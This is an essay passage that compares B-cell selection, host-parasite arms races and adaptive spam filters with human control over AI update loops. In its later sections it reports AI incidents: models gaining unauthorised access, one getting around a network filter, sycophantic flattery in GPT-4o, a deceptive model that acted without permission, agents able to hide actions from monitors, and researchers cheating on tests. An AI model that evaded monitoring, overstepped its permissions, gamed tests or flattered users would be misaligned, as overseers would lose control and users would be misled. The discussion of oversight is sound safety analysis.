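White blood cells called B cells carry antibodies on their surface as receptors. The body arrives at a good one in four steps:

1. Each new B cell builds its receptor by joining gene segments at random.
2. The body removes most cells whose receptors react strongly to its own molecules, or makes them build a new receptor. Much of this happens before the cells leave the bone marrow.
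3. When an invader arrives, the few B cells that happen to bind it multiply.
4. Some of their descendants gather in germinal centres, temporary structures in the lymph nodes and spleen, where their antibody genes mutate. Cells that now bind the invader better keep dividing, and most of the others die.

The first step produces many different receptors from a small number of gene segments. *Strategies for B-Cell Receptor Repertoire Analysis in Primary Immunodeficiencies* counts at least 38, 25 and 6 segments of three types for the receptor's heavy chain, which makes 5,700 combinations. The light chain has 324 combinations, so the two chains together have about 1.8 million. Enzymes also add and remove DNA where the segments join, which raises the estimated total above 10¹². According to *Antibodies and cryptographic hash functions*, one person has only 10⁷ to 10¹⁰ distinct receptors at a time.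 That is at most about 1% of the possible receptors.

In germinal centres, antibody genes mutate about a million times faster than other genes, at roughly one change per thousand bases per cell division. *Understanding repertoire sequencing data through a multiscale computational model* applies this rate to a heavy chain of 400 bases, which gives 0.4 mutations per division, so about a third of divisions change the chain. *Mathematical model of broadly reactive plasma cell production* assumes that 18% of mutations improve the receptor, 30% harm it and nearly all the rest are neutral. Although most mutations don't help, repeated selection can make antibodies bind about 100 times better. Zhang and Shakhnovich (2010), in *Optimality of Mutation and Selection in Germinal Centers*, calculated that the best mutation rate is close to the one observed in the body, since a lower rate would produce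 too few improvements and a higher one would destroy too many good receptors.

A successful B cell sometimes divides several times in a row before its descendants' receptors are tested. At 0.4 mutations per division, six divisions would leave only 9% of the descendants with the original heavy chain. *Transient silencing of hypermutation preserves B cell affinity during clonal bursting* reports experiments on mice in which germinal centres largely stopped mutation during these bursts. The body thus avoids accumulating changes faster than it can test them.

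The body usually takes about a week to produce useful amounts of antibody against a new microbe, and the antibodies keep improving for weeks afterwards. In a second infection with the same microbe, it needs only a few days, because some of the cells selected during the first infection survive as memory cells. Until the antibodies arrive, the body relies on defences that start within hours and don't depend on an exact match, such as fever and cells that swallow microbes.

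The receptors change constantly, but the procedure that selects them stays much the same throughout a person's life. *Immunoglobulins or Antibodies* notes that mutation leaves the B cell's other genes unchanged. This resembles the automatic update loop for a spam filter, which keeps changing the filter's weights to minimise the same loss. The immune system's "loss" is also narrow. Germinal centres select cells for how well they bind a target, even when the target is harmless pollen and the antibodies cause hay fever. Under the causal test for agency, the process is therefore at most an agent with respect to binding, not the patient's health.

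### Attacking the body and losing to HIV

Autoimmune diseases are among the immune system's most harmful false alarms. In type 1 diabetes, for example, immune cells destroy the cells that make insulin. The body could reduce this risk by removing every immune cell that reacts even weakly to its own molecules, but it would then miss microbes that resemble those molecules. Some bacteria that infect the throat have this resemblance, and antibodies against them can also attack the heart, which causes rheumatic fever.

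HIV mutates faster than the immune system can adapt to it. The virus makes roughly one error per 30,000 letters when it copies its genome of about 10,000 letters, so about a third of new copies contain a mutation. An untreated patient produces on the order of ten billion virus particles a day, enough for every possible one-letter change to occur many times daily. The patient's antibodies keep adapting, but they typically work better against the virus of several months ago than against the current one. HIV also kills the T cells that help B cells respond, which weakens the immune system's ability to adapt.

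The immune system adapts, as the objection says a defender must, but it still loses to HIV. A fixed combination of drugs does much better because it leaves the virus too few ways to escape. As a simplified example, suppose that a particular one-letter change occurs in one of every 100,000 copies. If that change defeats a drug, an untreated patient who makes 10¹⁰ virus particles a day already makes 100,000 resistant ones. If the doctor gives three drugs that each require a different change, all three changes occur together in one of every 10¹⁵ copies, or about once in 100,000 days. Patients who miss doses give the virus a chance to acquire the changes one at a time.

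### Running to stay in place

In 1973 the evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen proposed that species face a similar problem with one another. As Solé (2022), in *Revisiting Leigh Van Valen’s “A New Evolutionary Law” (1973)*, explains, Van Valen found that the number of surviving species in a group falls as

*N(t)* = *N₀e*^(−*λt*),

where *N₀* is the original number and the extinction rate *λ* is constant. If *λ* is 0.1 per million years, half the species disappear in about seven million years, and half the remainder in the next seven. A species that has already lasted twenty million years is no safer than a new one.

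This is surprising if evolution makes species better adapted over time. Van Valen proposed that their enemies and competitors improve as well. He called this the Red Queen hypothesis, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. Later researchers questioned how well fossils support the constant rate, and climate may matter more than rival species over long periods. *Reining in the Red Queen* (Vermeij and Roopnarine, 2013) also found that a simple game with three species rarely led all of them to keep adapting. Hosts and parasites provide better evidence because researchers can watch them adapt over a few years or less.

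Some of these contests cycle rather than escalate. *Running with the Red Queen* (Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues, 2014) describes cases in which parasites adapt to the most common type of host, a rare type then spreads because few parasites can infect it, and the parasites adapt to that type in turn. The spammers in Dalvi and colleagues' game similarly kept dropping and reviving the same disguise. In other contests, each side becomes stronger, as when newts evolve more poison and the snakes that eat them evolve more resistance. Such an arms race may stop because further strength would do more harm than good, or end with one side's extinction.

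In *Host–parasite 'Red Queen' dynamics archived in pond sediment* (2007), Decaestecker, Gaba and colleagues tested the idea with water fleas from a Belgian pond and a bacterium that stops them reproducing. Both leave dormant forms in the mud, so the researchers could revive them from layers that each covered two to four years. They exposed the water fleas from each layer to parasites from the same layer, the one below and the one above. On average, parasites from the same period infected 65% of the water fleas, older parasites 55% and later ones 57%. The parasites had adapted to the hosts around them within a few years, then lost some of their ability to infect those earlier hosts as the host population changed.

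The evidence is somewhat fragile because the difference was clear in an experiment with three samples of parasites per layer but not significant overall in a second experiment with one sample per layer. Later parasites also made more spores and reduced their hosts' reproduction more, but the infection rate showed no trend over the decades, so looking at it alone would suggest that the hosts were keeping up. A company that counts successful attacks without measuring the damage from each could similarly miss that attacks are becoming more harmful.

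A laboratory experiment gives a clearer comparison between opponents that adapt and opponents that don't. In *Running with the Red Queen*, Morran, Schmidt and colleagues (2011) raised tiny worms with a bacterium that can kill them within a day. Some worms could only fertilise themselves, some could only mate with others, and some could do either. Mating mixes the parents' genes, which produces more varied offspring. The researchers kept five populations of each type under each of three conditions. In one condition, they infected each new generation with bacteria taken from worms that had died within 24 hours, so the bacteria evolved to be deadlier.

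| Worms | No deadly bacteria | Bacteria that never change | Bacteria that evolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only fertilise themselves | All survive | All survive | All die out within 20 generations |
| Can do either | All survive | All survive; mating rises above 70%, then falls back | All survive; mating rises above 70% and stays high |
| Only mate | All survive | All survive | All survive |

The experiment supports the objection's claim that adaptive opponents are different. Worms that could either fertilise themselves or mate with others soon returned to mostly fertilising themselves against unchanging bacteria, but they needed new variety in every generation against evolving bacteria. The populations that died out weren't fixed either, since they could also mutate and undergo selection. But they had less variety to select from, and after ten generations of coevolution they were dying at more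 than three times the original rate. They adapted too slowly, and the survivors needed to adapt faster but didn't need foresight.

Other experiments limit how far this result applies. Masri, Schulte and colleagues (2013), in *Sex differences in host defence interfere with parasite-mediated selection for outcrossing*, tested the same species of worm with a different bacterium. The share of males fell because the parasite harmed them more. Slowinski, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *High parasite virulence necessary for the maintenance of host outcrossing*, concluded that only very harmful parasites keep worms mating. Real hosts also face several parasites at once. Auld, Hall and Duffy (2012), in *Epidemiology of a Daphnia-Multiparasite System and Its Implications for the Red Queen*, found that in a North American water flea, resistance to one parasite didn't come with resistance to another,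 more common one.

Wild hosts can also lose to pathogens. A fungus from Asia killed billions of American chestnut trees in the first half of the twentieth century, and the species now survives largely as sprouts that the fungus kills before they mature. A chestnut takes years to produce seeds, while the fungus spreads new spores every season. Humans reproduce slowly too, but the human body partly makes up for slow evolution between generations by putting millions of B cells through several rounds of selection in a few weeks.

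### Choosing next winter's flu vaccine

Influenza vaccines prompt the immune system to adapt to particular viruses, but people have to keep updating the vaccines because the viruses evolve. According to *Recommended composition of influenza virus vaccines* (2026), WHO experts meet every February to choose viruses for the northern winter and every September for the southern one. Factories then need several months to make the doses.

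In 2025 the schedule missed an important change, because a new form of the A(H3N2) virus, called subclade K, appeared after WHO had made its February choice. *Interim Estimates of 2025–26 Seasonal Influenza Vaccine Effectiveness*, by Maloney, Reeves and colleagues, says that the CDC, America's public health agency, identified it in June, though the CDC's *Circulation of Drifted Influenza A(H3N2) Viruses Compared and Clinical Implications* (2025) says August. Subclade K made up about 93% of the A(H3N2) viruses that American laboratories characterised that season. According to CIDRAP's *WHO updates all 3 viral strains*, it also appeared too late for the southern vaccine of 2026. WHO changed all three recommended viruses in February 2026, so northern countries could expect an updated A(H3N2) component more than a year after the CDC identified subclade K.

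The old vaccine still helped. Effectiveness is 1 minus the odds ratio, which is the odds of vaccination among patients with flu divided by the odds among similar patients without it. Maloney and colleagues estimated effectiveness against outpatient visits at 38–41% for children and 22–34% for adults, and against hospital admission at 41% for children and 30% for adults. *Influenza vaccine effectiveness from nine studies during drifted A(H3N2) subclade K predominance* (2026) reports effectiveness of 25–45% at all ages in Europe, similar to other seasons.

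These estimates depend heavily on statistical adjustment. Among hospitalised American adults, 37% of those with flu and 40% of those without it had received the vaccine, which would mean an effectiveness of about 12%. Adjusting for age, location, date and other differences raised it to 30%. Such adjustments are reasonable, because older people differ from younger ones in both vaccination and illness, but they can still be wrong. Even modest protection can keep many people out of hospital, because so many catch flu. Maloney and colleagues cite an estimate that vaccines prevented 71,000 American hospital admissions in 2022–23, when effectiveness was also 30%.

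An autonomous agent in charge of the vaccine would have had the same problem in February 2025, because nobody had identified subclade K yet. It might have ordered a change that summer, but it would still have needed factories that could deliver new doses by autumn. Faster production would therefore help a human committee too, if the committee met later.

### Immune systems for computers

The computer scientist Stephanie Forrest and her colleagues tried to protect computers the way the immune system protects the body. Their "negative selection" method, published in 1994, generates random strings of data as detectors, discards any that match the computer's normal data, and raises an alarm if any of the remaining detectors later matches data on the computer. The method needs no examples of attacks, and each computer can have a different set of detectors, so an attacker who evades detection on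 one computer may still be caught on another.

The method needs much more computation when a computer has a lot of normal data. If a random detector matches any given string with probability *p*, its chance of surviving screening against *n* unrelated normal strings is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. When *p* is 1%, about 300 surviving detectors would catch 95% of abnormal strings. To get them, the computer must generate about 820 candidates if there are 100 normal strings, but about seven million if there are 1,000. Forrest's group later found faster ways to make detectors, but some abnormal strings resemble normal ones so closely that no surviving detector can match them.

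The group's best-known system, from 1996, dropped the random detectors. It recorded the short sequences of requests, such as opening a file, that a program normally makes to the operating system, and treated unfamiliar sequences as suspicious. In 2002 David Wagner and Paolo Soto showed that an attacker could evade such a system by adding harmless requests until every short sequence looked familiar, much as spammers pad their messages with innocent words.

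Another of the group's systems monitored network connections with random detectors, relied on a person to confirm its alarms, and replaced detectors that raised false ones. Looking for unusual behaviour became a common part of computer security, but using random detectors did not, and ordinary statistical methods often worked at least as well. Part of the trouble is that a computer's normal behaviour changes whenever somebody installs new software, while a body's own molecules change much less.

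### What selection costs and what it can produce

*Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution* (Levins and Lewontin, 1983) says that Darwin's theory explains how a population can change while each of its members stays the same. The mix of types changes as some survive and others disappear. A company that keeps many frozen spam filters and replaces the worst ones could adapt in this way, with no more foresight than Ashby's homeostat. Drexler's model can therefore include systems that adapt to opponents without a planner.

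But selection needs many candidates and improves through their failures. If one candidate in a million can stop a new attack, a population of a thousand has a 0.1% chance of including one that works, while ten million almost certainly do. A body can survive losing millions of B cells. A mail provider can test thousands of filters on stored messages, but a hospital can't let intruders into its network to see which of a thousand defences fail. In the simulations of *Red Queen dynamics in multi-host and multi-parasite interaction system*, the cycles continued only as long as hosts could recover from near-extinction, and a bank that fraudsters had almost ruined might not recover.

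The biological comparison also helps the objector, because natural selection eventually produced animals that pursue goals. Richard Ngo has cited this precedent in discussing AI agents. A fox can learn where rabbits live and try another route when one is blocked, so it can adapt much faster than foxes evolve. An unplanned selection process can therefore produce planners if planning helps the candidates survive.

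Germinal centres have existed for a very long time without producing B cells that plan, probably because they select for binding one target over a few weeks, and a B cell can do little that would make planning useful. Foxes evolved over millions of years under selection for survival and reproduction in general, with bodies that could act on the world in many ways. An update loop that tests filters on last month's mail is much more like a germinal centre. A loop that kept whichever AI systems earned the most money over several years, by any permitted means, would be closer to the conditions that produced foxes.

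Narrow selection can go wrong even when it produces nothing that plans. The process that mutates antibody genes occasionally damages a gene that controls growth, and the B cell then multiplies whether or not it binds an invader. Many lymphomas, which are cancers of the immune system, begin this way in germinal centres.

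## Human control over how services are updated

People who run an update loop can limit what it may alter, test each change before using it, and go back to an earlier version. A mutated B cell, by contrast, can start dividing before the body has any way to check whether the mutation is dangerous. Limiting, testing and reversing updates takes time, which an adaptive opponent can use. The length of the delay depends largely on which checks have to wait for a person.

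### A loop with limits

Suppose a mail provider wants to update its spam filter every day without giving the update loop open-ended powers. It could adopt these rules:

- The loop always minimises the same loss, which counts missed spam and misplaced wanted mail. People decide how much weight each gets.
- The filter may read and score a message, then deliver it or set it aside. No update can add to these actions.
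- The loop may change only the filter's weights, using reports from established accounts. It can't alter its own tests, training program or records.
- Each new version must pass tests on held-out mail, which the loop never trains on, and on spam that a red team has disguised.
- A version that passes goes to 1% of mailboxes, then 10%, then all of them.
- The previous version stays ready, and a separate program restores it if complaints rise above a set level.
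- People approve a few emergency actions in advance, such as holding suspicious messages for up to two days.

The other rules depend on keeping the loop away from its own tests, since it could pass any update if it were able to edit them. This is a practical concern because some of the AI researchers in Chen and colleagues' study tried to cheat on their tests. The filter also has to set messages aside instead of deleting them, because restoring last week's weights wouldn't recover a deleted message.

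In Drexler's terms, people guide and monitor this loop, and participate only when a change falls outside its limits.

### What approval costs

Suppose spammers find a new trick, and the provider's staff approve updates at a meeting each morning. An update might then take 40 hours.

| Gate | Hours | Can a program run it? |
|---|---|---|
| Gather enough reports | 6 | Yes |
| Remove planted reports | 1 | Yes, if people check a sample |
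| Retrain the filter | 2 | Yes |
| Test the new version | 3 | Yes, against limits that people set |
| Approve the release | 20 | Yes, for changes within the limits |
| Release in stages | 8 | Yes |

If spammers need 60 hours after each update to find another trick, the simple formula *d*/(*a* + *d*) implies that the gap is open 40% of the time. Letting a program approve routine updates immediately would cut this to 25%. An on-call engineer who answered within an hour would cut it to 26%, so nearly all the delay that human approval adds comes from waiting for the meeting.

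An average also understates how much an opponent can exploit a fixed timetable. If the tests finish at 5 p.m. on Friday and the next meeting is at 9 a.m. on Monday, approval takes 64 hours and the whole update takes 84. Spammers who always timed their tricks to meet this delay would have an open gap 58% of the time.

The emergency action helps more than faster approval. Suppose the provider starts holding suspicious messages after six hours, when it has enough reports, and this stops 80% of the new spam. The amount that gets through over the 40 hours then equals 6 + 0.2 × 34 = 12.8 hours of spam without a hold, or 13% of the 100-hour cycle, even with the morning meeting. Adding the engineer on call would lower this only to 11%. However, the hold delays some wanted mail, and the calculation assumes that spammers don't start working around it before the update arrives.

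Most of the tests compare a number with a limit, so programs can run them. For example, if a new version makes no mistakes on 6,000 randomly chosen wanted messages, the provider can be 95% confident that it misplaces fewer than one in 2,000 of them. People still have to choose that limit and decide whether the filter may use a new kind of data.

Staged release catches faults that the tests miss, but only if they are common enough. With 100,000 mailboxes, a fault that affects one mailbox in 10,000 has about a 10% chance of appearing in the first stage and a 63% chance by the end of the second. Early stages also let spammers see how the update behaves before most users have it. If spammers have 100 test accounts, there is a 63% chance that at least one is in the first 1% of mailboxes, so the provider should choose accounts it has reason to trust for the early stages.

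### Rules that approve changes in advance

American regulators already let medical device makers work in a similar way. A manufacturer normally needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to make significant changes to an authorised device. Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA authorises planned changes as part of the original application, and the manufacturer can then make them without submitting a new one, as Ropes & Gray's *FDA finalizes guidance on predetermined change control plans* (2024) explains. The agency finalised its guidance in December 2024 and issued the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025.

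According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan describes the changes, sets out how the manufacturer will develop, validate and implement them, and assesses their effects. For example, the maker of software that looks for tumours in scans might state that it will retrain the software on images from new scanners and release only versions that find at least as many tumours as the original, with no more false alarms. To make the software look for a different disease, the maker would probably have to apply again.

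Scanners don't change in order to fool the software, so this manufacturer can foresee most of the updates it will need. A fraud detector's owner can't list the tricks fraudsters will use next year, but could still declare how the update loop will respond to them, including which data it will use, which tests each version must pass and when a person must decide.

The European Union's AI Act treats high-risk systems, such as those that judge creditworthiness, in much the same way, although these rules don't apply yet. A provider must assess such a system before putting it on the market, and again after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the first assessment didn't foresee and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For a system that continues to learn in use, changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment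 and included them in the technical documentation. The provider must also reduce the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs.

How much this restrains a provider depends on how precisely it must describe the changes. A description such as "The weights will change as users report errors" would cover nearly any retraining. The Act also leaves out many contested services. Spam filters are not on its high-risk list, the creditworthiness entry excludes fraud detection, and systems used only for military purposes are exempt.

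Bank regulators rely more on a bank's own procedures. In April 2026, three American agencies replaced guidance from 2011 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Under the new guidance, a bank generally validates a model before first using it, checking whether it works as expected and where it might fail. The bank then monitors the model against performance thresholds it has set. If the model falls outside them, the bank considers adjusting or rebuilding it, and no regulator has to approve each new version. In an urgent case, a bank can use a model before validation is complete if it adds controls such as limits on use or closer monitoring. This lets a bank with a fraud detector respond quickly to a new trick.

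The guidance also recommends "effective challenge", or criticism from experts who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get a model changed. But the guidance is mainly meant for banks with over $30 billion in assets, and regulators won't criticise a bank just for not following it. It also excludes generative and agentic AI, for which banks have to work out their own controls. The guidance can cover an automatic loop that retrains a conventional fraud model, but not a loop in which AI agents redesign the detector. People have more reason to want rules for the agents.

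All three sets of rules treat a change of purpose as more serious than retraining. This fits the distinction between a service's weights, which retraining changes, and its specification, which sets out its purpose.

### Two updates that went wrong

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent its customers' Windows computers a small file of detection data, intended to catch newly observed attack techniques. The file made the computers crash. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but by Microsoft's estimate it had already affected 8.5 million machines. Many couldn't run long enough to receive the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. Some airlines and hospitals needed days to recover.

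According to CrowdStrike's own review, the new data file relied on 21 inputs, but the software on the computers supplied only 20. A bug in the program that checked such files let this one through. CrowdStrike had also trusted the file partly because earlier files of the same type had caused no trouble. The company released new versions of its software in stages, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind, but it sent detection data to everyone at once because that data is supposed to counter new attacks quickly.

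A staged release would have delayed this update very little. The computers crashed almost immediately, so an hour's trial on 1% of them would have revealed the fault and limited the damage to roughly 85,000 machines. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged release for detection data and given customers more control over when they receive it. The case also shows why a rollback mechanism must work even when the new version fails.

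On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users. The new version flattered them and agreed with them far too readily, even when they described harmful plans or mistaken beliefs. By 27 April, OpenAI had recognised the problem and changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. The company began restoring the previous version the next day and finished about 24 hours later.

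OpenAI had run automated tests and a trial with a small group of users, and both had looked good. Some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour seemed slightly off, but they didn't have the authority to stop the release. The company had no release test for sycophancy and trusted the favourable results. One change in the update had trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes reward flattery, so a longer trial scored by the same ratings might have made the update look even better.

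### Pausing the training loop

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Both companies then stopped parts of their process for producing new models.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and put its largest planned training run on hold. It also describes a stricter monitoring system, in which detectors check each token the model produces and send anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging something. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the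 activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

Anthropic's pause was narrower. It flagged problems in more than 10% of its training exercises and rebuilt its training system, as Dey reports in *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks*. It also paused some higher-risk exercises for several weeks while it added a system to avoid rewarding models for evading monitoring. Some exercises were still awaiting human review at the end of August.

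Anthropic also halted outside cybersecurity tests for several weeks. According to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*, Anthropic resumed them with a classifier that blocks an attempted escape, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier's response is an emergency action approved in advance, and the person is involved only after the program has acted. Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, note that Anthropic had previously said it wouldn't need to pause if its safety guardrails were followed.

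Detecting a problem doesn't guarantee that it will be stopped quickly. On 20 September, a model in training at OpenAI got around a network filter and consulted an outside chatbot. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) gives the times.

| Step | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Monitoring system flags the behaviour | Up to 15 minutes |
| A person starts to review it | 3 minutes |
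| The run stops | About 2½ hours |

Detection and the wait for a reviewer took at most 18 minutes, about a tenth of the total. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, which confused the staff. OpenAI then paused training and internal use of its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The control is part of the system that runs the models, so researchers don't have to build one for each project.

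These pauses show that a company can stop its training loop for days or weeks when it has a strong enough reason. They also slowed OpenAI down less than it seems, because customers could still use the existing models and OpenAI could still add filters to them. A security company that stopped all updates to its malware detector for 11 days would be in a much worse position.

### Safety cases before training continues

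On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a more regular check, which would require structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the use of safety cases to safety-critical industries, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggested that AI developers use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

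In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜 describes a proposal with several checks on the people who want to proceed with a training run. Someone outside the training team writes a dissent report that looks for weaknesses in the argument for proceeding, and the team has to respond. The senior reviewers include a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. A new security flaw that undermines the argument triggers a plan to pause every affected run.

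The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the proposal covers only reinforcement learning, so it wouldn't govern what happens after release. In November, however, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety reviews before a model moves from research to staff use, and from staff use to public release. OpenAI acknowledges that the new requirements slow its releases.

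Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the proposal would be a great improvement but not enough for sufficiently advanced AI. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, he worries that it relies on enumerating risks, and he wants more people to have a veto, including the board and technical staff. He would also count an attempted violation as an incident even if the safeguards stopped it. That would make sense for any update loop with an adaptive opponent, since a failed attempt shows what the opponent is looking for.

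### When approval becomes a formality

Critics can reply that people approve whatever their employer needs them to approve, and there is good evidence of this from before the Hugging Face attack. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times article reprinted by DT Next, reports that two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company wasn't monitoring new models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go as fast as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees said the company added no extra security after their warning.

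In September 2026 OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra from release. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to act without a user's permission. The decision is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if it badly needed a release, because the predecessor was less than a month old and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as a normal one, saying the model wouldn't have been good for users.

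Automating the routine checks can make human approval more meaningful. If a provider sends one reviewer two updates a day, about 60 a month, and nearly all are harmless, the reviewer will probably stop reading them closely. If a program approves 95% of them, the reviewer sees only three a month. The provider can also measure the reviewer's attention by occasionally submitting a deliberately faulty update. Airports test baggage screeners this way, by adding fake images of weapons to their scans.

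Automated gates can fail too, particularly if the system under review learns how they work. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

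Removing people from the slower approval gates would do little to stop opponents from exploiting the delay. The objection that they exploit it is strongest when the opponents are intruders who can change tactics in seconds, but hardly any tested update could arrive that fast, with or without a person's approval.

### Small changes that add up

Even if people check every update properly, the updates may add up to a change that nobody would have approved. Suppose a spam filter marks 0.05% of wanted mail as spam, and the provider accepts any update that raises this rate by no more than 0.02 percentage points. If every weekly update uses the full allowance, the rate reaches 1.05% after 50 weeks, 21 times the original. If the provider also sets a permanent ceiling of 0.1%, it would reject the third such update, which would bring the rate to 0.11%.

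GPT-4o is probably the best evidence that changes can cause problems together even when each looks beneficial. OpenAI's review concluded that several changes in the April update had each looked beneficial but may have combined to make the model sycophantic. OpenAI released the changes together, so testing the final version for sycophancy could have caught the problem. When changes are spread over a year, testers also need to compare the latest version with a much older one. The FDA asks manufacturers to assess the changes in a plan both individually and collectively.

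An adaptive opponent makes such comparisons harder, because a filter's results on last year's spam don't reliably predict its results on this year's. But spammers don't change the wanted mail, so the provider can test for false alarms with a largely permanent set of wanted messages, while its red team continually replaces the test spam.

Permissions can accumulate in the same way. A provider might let its loop read linked websites to stop one trick, contact senders to stop another and suspend accounts to stop a third. Each permission may be reasonable, but together they turn a filter into a system that can investigate and punish people. If every new permission expires after a few months, someone has to decide whether the loop still needs it. Reviewers can also compare the current list with the original one and judge all the changes as if they were a single request.
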